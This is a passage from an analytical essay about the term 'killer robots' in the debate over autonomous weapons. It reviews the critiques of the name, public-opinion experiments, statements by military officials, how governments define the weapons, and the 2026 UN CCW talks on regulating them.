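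Scharre's response, which begins in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), was friendlier. He wrote that people who agreed on what was technically feasible could still disagree about the outcome, which depended as much on politics and institutions as on engineering. By then the two sides broadly agreed about the machine but disagreed about whether governments would build it in huge numbers and lose control of it.

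Russell says that stills from the film gradually began to replace Terminators in press illustrations, which gave people a more realistic picture of the weapon. But when he presented the film in Geneva, the Russian ambassador still made the old charge. He asked angrily why they were discussing science fiction and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The new name was also no gentler than "killer robots", so the film did not make the subject less alarming.

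### Whether a weapon can be a killer

Ganascia and colleagues also objected to the word "killer" because it suggests a robot that intends to kill and is even conscious of the intention, which they said makes no sense for a machine. They wrote that people don't speak of a "killer missile" when a missile kills someone. They thought the term hindered ethical discussion and was meant to manipulate the public. Evan Ackerman had made a similar point about motive in 2012. On this view, an autonomous weapon is a tool, and the killers are the people who use it.

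People attribute minds to robots. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* (Millar and Moon, 2015), a paper on polling people about autonomous weapons, describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie chatted with volunteers, joked and complimented them, then wrongly refused them a $20 prize. Afterwards, half of them said it was conscious, and 73 per cent believed it could think. They blamed it less than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. If people reacted to weapons in the same way, they might blame the machine partly for a massacre, and put less blame on the officer who launched it.

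Still, Robovie behaved like a person for some time before it did anything wrong, which a drone would not do. The experiment also did not involve the word "killer". Millar and Moon were not surprised that the word had made no difference in Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey, where it was buried in the campaign's long name. They also pointed out that kinder words could have a similar effect. A pollster who asks about robots that "guard" a country also gives the machine a human role, and respondents may feel sympathy for it.

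The campaigners can't easily give up this way of speaking, because some of their best arguments depend on it. One is Robert Sparrow's argument about the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. If the aircraft is a tool, the commander who sent it killed them, perhaps recklessly, just as if he had fired a badly aimed shell. Responsibility is hard to assign only if the aircraft made its own choice between the commander's order and the deaths. The claim that machines should not make life-and-death decisions also assumes that they can make them.

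Opponents of a ban also speak this way. When Ronald Arkin claims that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, he treats both as fighters who can obey or break the law, and nobody would compare a soldier with a rifle in that way. Scharre said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that an autonomous weapon "makes its own decisions", although people design, build and deploy it.

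Russell's comparison with chess lets us describe a machine's choices without attributing a mind to it. Programmers do not choose a chess program's moves. Once started, the program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and calculates what to do. A weapon could choose a target in the same way, based on what its camera sees after launch, with "no evil intent, no self-awareness". Most objections to autonomous weapons need only this sense of "decide". Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs the soldiers deliberately, seems to need more. "Killer" also suggests more, and to that extent the critics are right about the word. But the campaign's claim that the machine would choose whom to kill correctly describes how it works.

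### Horowitz's experiment and the context of the question

Horowitz suspected that a bare question about autonomous weapons would make people think of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Millar and Moon called this "Terminator Bias". If the bias was real, Carpenter might have measured Americans' opinions of film robots, even when her questions used dry language.

In 2015 Horowitz surveyed Americans, describing autonomous weapon systems in much the same words as Carpenter had. One group read only this description before saying whether it approved of the United States developing the weapons. Other groups also read that the military would use them, either to protect American personnel on ships and bases or to attack. Within each use, some read that the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives and others that they would not.

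Horowitz published the results in the journal *Research & Politics* in 2016. Among people who read no scenario, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. He called the increase significant, while Carpenter wrote of the same results that these respondents were "somewhat less averse". He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, which did not represent the whole country. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the "public conscience" protected by the Martens clause.

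Horowitz varied the context but not the label. All the groups read the words "autonomous weapon systems", so his experiment can't show how the phrase "killer robots" affects people's answers. It also can't isolate the effect of Terminator Bias. A scenario about defending a ship may lead respondents to picture a more realistic machine than the Terminator, but it also gives them a reason to want the weapon, and either could have raised support.

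Carpenter criticised the paper on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She argued that pollsters should not lead people before asking what they think. She also wrote that Horowitz had chosen only scenarios that favoured the weapons and had left out those that her own respondents had worried about, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. In her view, he had measured when people would set aside their moral objections for practical reasons. She argued that a conscience is supposed to hold out against such reasons, and compared his approach with polls about torture that ask people to imagine a ticking bomb.

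Most supporters of the weapons in her own survey had said they wanted to protect their country's forces, and very few had mentioned saving civilians. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, and some cited fears of a dystopian future.

Horowitz answered on the same blog that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how firm the opposition was. Carpenter had already shown that people disliked the weapons, so the informative test was whether good news about them would change minds. He had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others, and he expected opposition to rise if people were told they were worse. He added that a question asked without such information is not neutral either, because someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones. In a longer version, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes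 and autonomous weapons*, he argued that the Martens clause does not rule out judging a weapon partly by its consequences.

Carpenter is right that the experiment could hardly have shown opposition growing, because none of its scenarios gave people a new reason to object. But Horowitz is right on the narrower point that many people's views on these weapons depend on what they think the weapons would do. That weakens the campaign's appeal to the public conscience. It gives little support to the charge against the name, because in his survey too, more people opposed the weapons than supported them, even though the description never mentioned killer robots.

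### Experiments and surveys since 2023

Later researchers tried to separate people who reject the weapons on principle from people who judge them by results. *Morally Opposed?*, by Horowitz and the political scientist Sarah Maxey, reported experiments in two waves of a large American election survey. They found that moral concerns persisted, but that some people objected to removing humans from decisions about life and death while others would change their minds depending on the outcome.

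A team led by Ondřej Rosendorf tested the question in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. The similar effects make it less likely that only Americans are sensitive to context. Like Horowitz, though, the team varied the facts about the weapons and not their name.

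The broadest evidence comes from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The survey asked how appropriate people found six military uses of artificial intelligence, ranging from analysing satellite images, through identifying possible targets for air strikes, to a "defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. Its description was, if anything, favourable, since it mentioned defence and enemy units but not killing or robots, although some respondents may still have thought of killer robots after more than a decade of headlines.

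The survey is also relevant to Scharre and Horowitz's original worry that the phrase would turn people against useful weapons as well. Jungherr and colleagues measured how strongly people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who objected more strongly were less likely to accept the fully autonomous weapon, but this objection was not broadly associated with their views of the six uses as a whole. Support for military AI in general depended more on whether people thought AI was good for society and on how hawkish they were. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

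The survey had no questions about homing torpedoes or smart bombs, and it can't show what people would have thought if nobody had talked about killer robots. But if the phrase had led the public to see a killer robot in every military use of software, strong opponents of autonomous killing should have been much more hostile to the other uses too.

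## Military officials, weapons in use and the name today, 2016 to 2026

Senior military officers have also used the Terminator image, and not always to dismiss the campaigners. Garamone reported in *Vice Chairman*, for the military's news service, that General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking officer in the United States, told a Washington audience in January 2016 that the world would soon face a "Terminator Conundrum". Selva wanted an international debate about intelligent weapons, and asked, "Where do we want to cross that line, and who crosses that first?", according to Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016).

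That August, Selva said the American military did not want weapons that decide what to kill and when, and that people would always be involved. Military.com headlined its report *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016). Selva also thought governments should examine laws that might stop anyone from building such a weapon, though he warned in the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'* that "there will be violators".

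Nils Melzer had shown diplomats a Terminator slide in 2014 to suggest that they were worrying about a fantasy. Selva used the same image for something an enemy might build but his own forces should not. Garamone (2016), reporting on the August talk for the Pentagon's news service, began by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be "so far-fetched", and then summarised the plot.

The image left it unclear where Selva drew the line. Press reports of the August talk put weapons that decide for themselves about ten years away. But a slide in Scharre's *The Terminator Dilemma* quotes Selva as saying, in the same month, that a completely robotic system able to decide whether to harm an adversary "is here", although "not terribly refined". C4ISRNET reported that he later compared general artificial intelligence to the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin of *Terminator 2*, and described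 it as a self-aware machine that thinks it knows right from wrong. The site added that the military was not interested in that. Giving up the crude system that Selva said already existed would be a real sacrifice for an army, unlike giving up a T-1000, which nobody can make.

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, criticised campaigners for drawing on the *Terminator* films. The subtitle of his official paper, *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), refers to thinking carefully about taking "killer robots" seriously, and its first section is headed "Temptations of sensationalism". Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, quote his complaint that activists had chosen "evocative 'Skynet' imagery" because it provoked emotion. If that was what people meant by killer robots, Ford asked, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" He denied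 that the world was on a slippery slope to Skynet.

Ford was unfair to the campaigners, who had been denying any connection with Skynet since 2012. But their campaign's name helped him, because he could agree with the public about a film without addressing which real weapons his government would give up.

### Definitions that fit no real weapon

Some governments have defined autonomous weapons as machines with humanlike understanding. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, complains that such definitions miss the weapons that armed forces are developing. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction" and whose individual actions might be unpredictable. Wyatt doubts that any state would want a weapon it could not predict, even if engineers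 could build one. A government that uses this definition can truthfully say it has no plans for autonomous weapons while it develops drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

China defined these weapons even more narrowly in April 2018, when it announced support for a ban on using them. Under its definition, such a weapon carries a lethal payload, needs no human control at any point in its task, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It also kills regardless of the circumstances and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

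The condition about stopping excludes ships' missile defence guns because the crew can override them. Wyatt thinks it very unlikely that any state would deploy a weapon it couldn't switch off. The condition about killing regardless of circumstances describes conduct that the laws of war already forbid. The campaign at first treated the announcement as a victory, but China had offered to ban the use of a weapon that nobody was likely to want.

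According to Wyatt, the campaign's formal definition started from the wording of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which does not require humanlike understanding. The name "killer robots" may lead people to picture a thinking machine, but it was Britain and China that defined the weapon as something close to one. Wyatt also says, though, that NGOs and smaller states often raise the prospect of weapons with very advanced artificial intelligence, which he considers unrealistic.

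Wyatt also calls "killer robot" a dysphemism, a deliberately harsh word used in place of a neutral one, and thinks it fixes attention on machines built to kill. Software that advises commanders, programs that carry out cyberattacks and robotic supply vehicles could all contribute to deaths without fitting the description. He would rather governments ask how much control a machine has over the "critical functions" of selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking targets. This is close to the campaign's formal definition, so on this point he objects mostly to the label.

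### Whether the stigma backfired

Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek, security scholars at Charles University in Prague, asked why the campaign still had no treaty after ten years, and concluded that its effort to stigmatise the weapons had worked against it. They don't oppose a ban. They argue that campaigners and their supporters made the danger look simpler and more urgent than experts would, which they call "over-securitization", and that this made the case easier to dismiss.

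As scientists, companies, officials and journalists took up the cause against autonomous weapons, the message became inconsistent. Human Rights Watch's definition of killer robots covered weapons that attack any kind of target, while Amnesty International's covered only those that attack people. The Dutch group PAX said that killer robots did not exist yet, but the website Stop Autonomous Weapons said that weapons able to select and kill people were "already here". Supporters also disagreed about whether a weapon must use artificial intelligence to count as a killer robot.

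Supporters tied the weapons to other fears, including an AI uprising, weapons of mass destruction and racial bias in software. The press also compared them to the Terminator. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that campaigners repeatedly tried to end that comparison, and they blame newspapers for most of it.

Their evidence that this did harm is what governments said in Geneva. In 2017 Russia called the lack of "working samples" the main problem in the discussion. In 2018 China said that the weapons had no clear definition and that many countries believed they did not exist.

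Solovyeva and Hynek picked these statements as illustrations, so the statements can't show how common the contradictions were. Some also came from newspapers and outside groups rather than the campaign. Above all, Russia and China may have pointed to the confusion because it suited them, so their complaints don't show that a clearer campaign would have changed their minds. Solovyeva and Hynek also concede that campaigners would have lost the sense of urgency if they had weighed every technical detail and every advantage of the weapons.

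By one account, the campaign had brought together almost 200 NGOs and won the support of more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize laureates. The number of states calling for a ban rose from five in 2014 to 29 by March 2020, not counting China. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the weapons. The name probably helped the campaign get headlines, though it is impossible to know how many of these supporters would have joined without it.

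Earlier disarmament campaigns won their treaties much faster. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that governments banned blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions in well under a decade each. They argue that stigmatising the laser worked because it had one well-defined effect, permanent blindness. Landmines also left a recognisable injury. Autonomous weapons don't, since a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target, and a different name would not have changed that.

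The earlier campaigns also faced different obstacles. The United States eventually accepted a ban on blinding lasers, which its forces could do without. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty outside the CCW, so Russia and China could not block it, and neither has joined. The talks on autonomous weapons have stayed inside the CCW, which decides by consensus, so a single state can stop an agreement. Human Rights Watch reported that at a meeting in August 2019, Russia and the United States again opposed negotiating a treaty.

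The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the best evidence so far on whether the name "killer robots" or military powers' opposition matters more. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

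The delegates argued about the wording of the text, but not about the phrase "killer robots". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text through the last night. Delegates first changed "framework protocol" to "protocol", and later to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they considered a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

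ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states had given themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Løvold, of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, called the result a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", although she accepted that people could see the glass as half empty.

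This makes it hard to believe that the campaign's rhetoric was the main obstacle. The proposals were in dry legal language, and Russia rejected even the word "negotiate". Solovyeva and Hynek recommended a less ambitious debate among experts, aimed at what everyone could accept. But the CCW had held expert discussions for years, and its expert group had adopted a heavily diluted report only two months before. Many governments also came to support binding rules, which would be odd if a frightening name had put them off. The name may have given officials such as Ford an easy reply, but the wish to stay free to develop the weapons gave Russia and the United States a stronger reason to refuse.

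### The name after weapons reached the battlefield

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is now called Stop Killer Robots, but its demands have changed more than its name. In 2013 it wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It now seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, which would allow some of them under rules. In Stop Killer Robots (2021), the group asked for a prohibition on all systems that use sensors to target people. It also increasingly leaves out the word "fully" and describes a weapon that applies force after its sensors, not a person, have determined the exact target, time and place.

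At the same time, the campaign has widened its concerns to policing, border control and "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data. The name "killer robots" fits these concerns less well. A border system that wrongly marks a traveller as a threat may do serious harm without killing anyone, and most people would not call it a robot.

Disarmament organisations once feared ridicule, but that fear no longer seems to keep respectable bodies away from the campaign. The city and canton of Geneva help to fund it. Nicole van Rooijen, its director since January 2025, spent more than a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross.

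The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also used to describe the weapons as still to come. Its *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) called for a treaty before military investments "make these weapons a reality". After the 2026 conference, van Rooijen said that autonomous weapons technology was already "being deployed on the battlefield".

The evidence that autonomous weapons are now in use is good for some weapons and poor for others. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone keeps a person involved in attacks. Solovyeva and Hynek note that it is difficult to establish afterwards whether a weapon was in autonomous mode. They add that companies may play down a drone's autonomy to avoid condemnation or exaggerate it to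 win customers. By November 2026, according to ABC News, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

The phrase "killer robots" doesn't make such cases easier to classify. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) uses it for weapons that find and attack targets without human oversight, and gives the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" drone as an example. Lushenko cites Russian Lancet drones that attack "preselected targets" without oversight as evidence that such weapons are already changing wars. But as with the homing torpedo, whether the Lancet is an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person selected the particular target or only a type of target.

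Journalists still use the phrase, with varying caution. In a November 2026 report carried by The Straits Times, Reuters gave the diplomats' term first and added that the weapons were "sometimes dubbed" killer robots. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) put the phrase in quotation marks, while the Associated Press story on ABC News used "AI-powered killer robots and drones" without them. Reuters had illustrated the first Geneva meeting with a picture from *The Terminator*, but its 2026 report appeared with a photograph of a Ukrainian strike drone near the front. The caption did not describe the drone as autonomous, so it may not have been one of the weapons in dispute.

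People who want a treaty don't always use the phrase "killer robots". Løvold writes "AI weapons". In a statement on the conference that he quotes, Van Rooijen refers to "autonomous weapons technology", although her organisation has "killer robots" in its name. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, didn't use the phrase in 2018 when he called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "morally repugnant".

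A newer criticism is that the debate over killer robots focuses on a small part of military artificial intelligence. Jungherr and colleagues call fully autonomous lethal weapons "only an edge case" among uses that include intelligence work, logistics and advice on targets. They cite the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, in which software reportedly helped to select the targets. Some reports credited the software with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. There were also reports of civilian casualties. If officers approved each target, the strikes did not involve autonomous weapons, and a treaty limited to those weapons would not have applied.

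Their paper also contains some evidence that the public debate is wider than that. It mentions the Pentagon's open dispute in 2026 with Anthropic, which wanted to restrict military uses of its AI systems. Van Rooijen also included "AI in the targeting cycle" when describing the technology already on the battlefield, a phrase that can mean software that recommends targets to a human officer.
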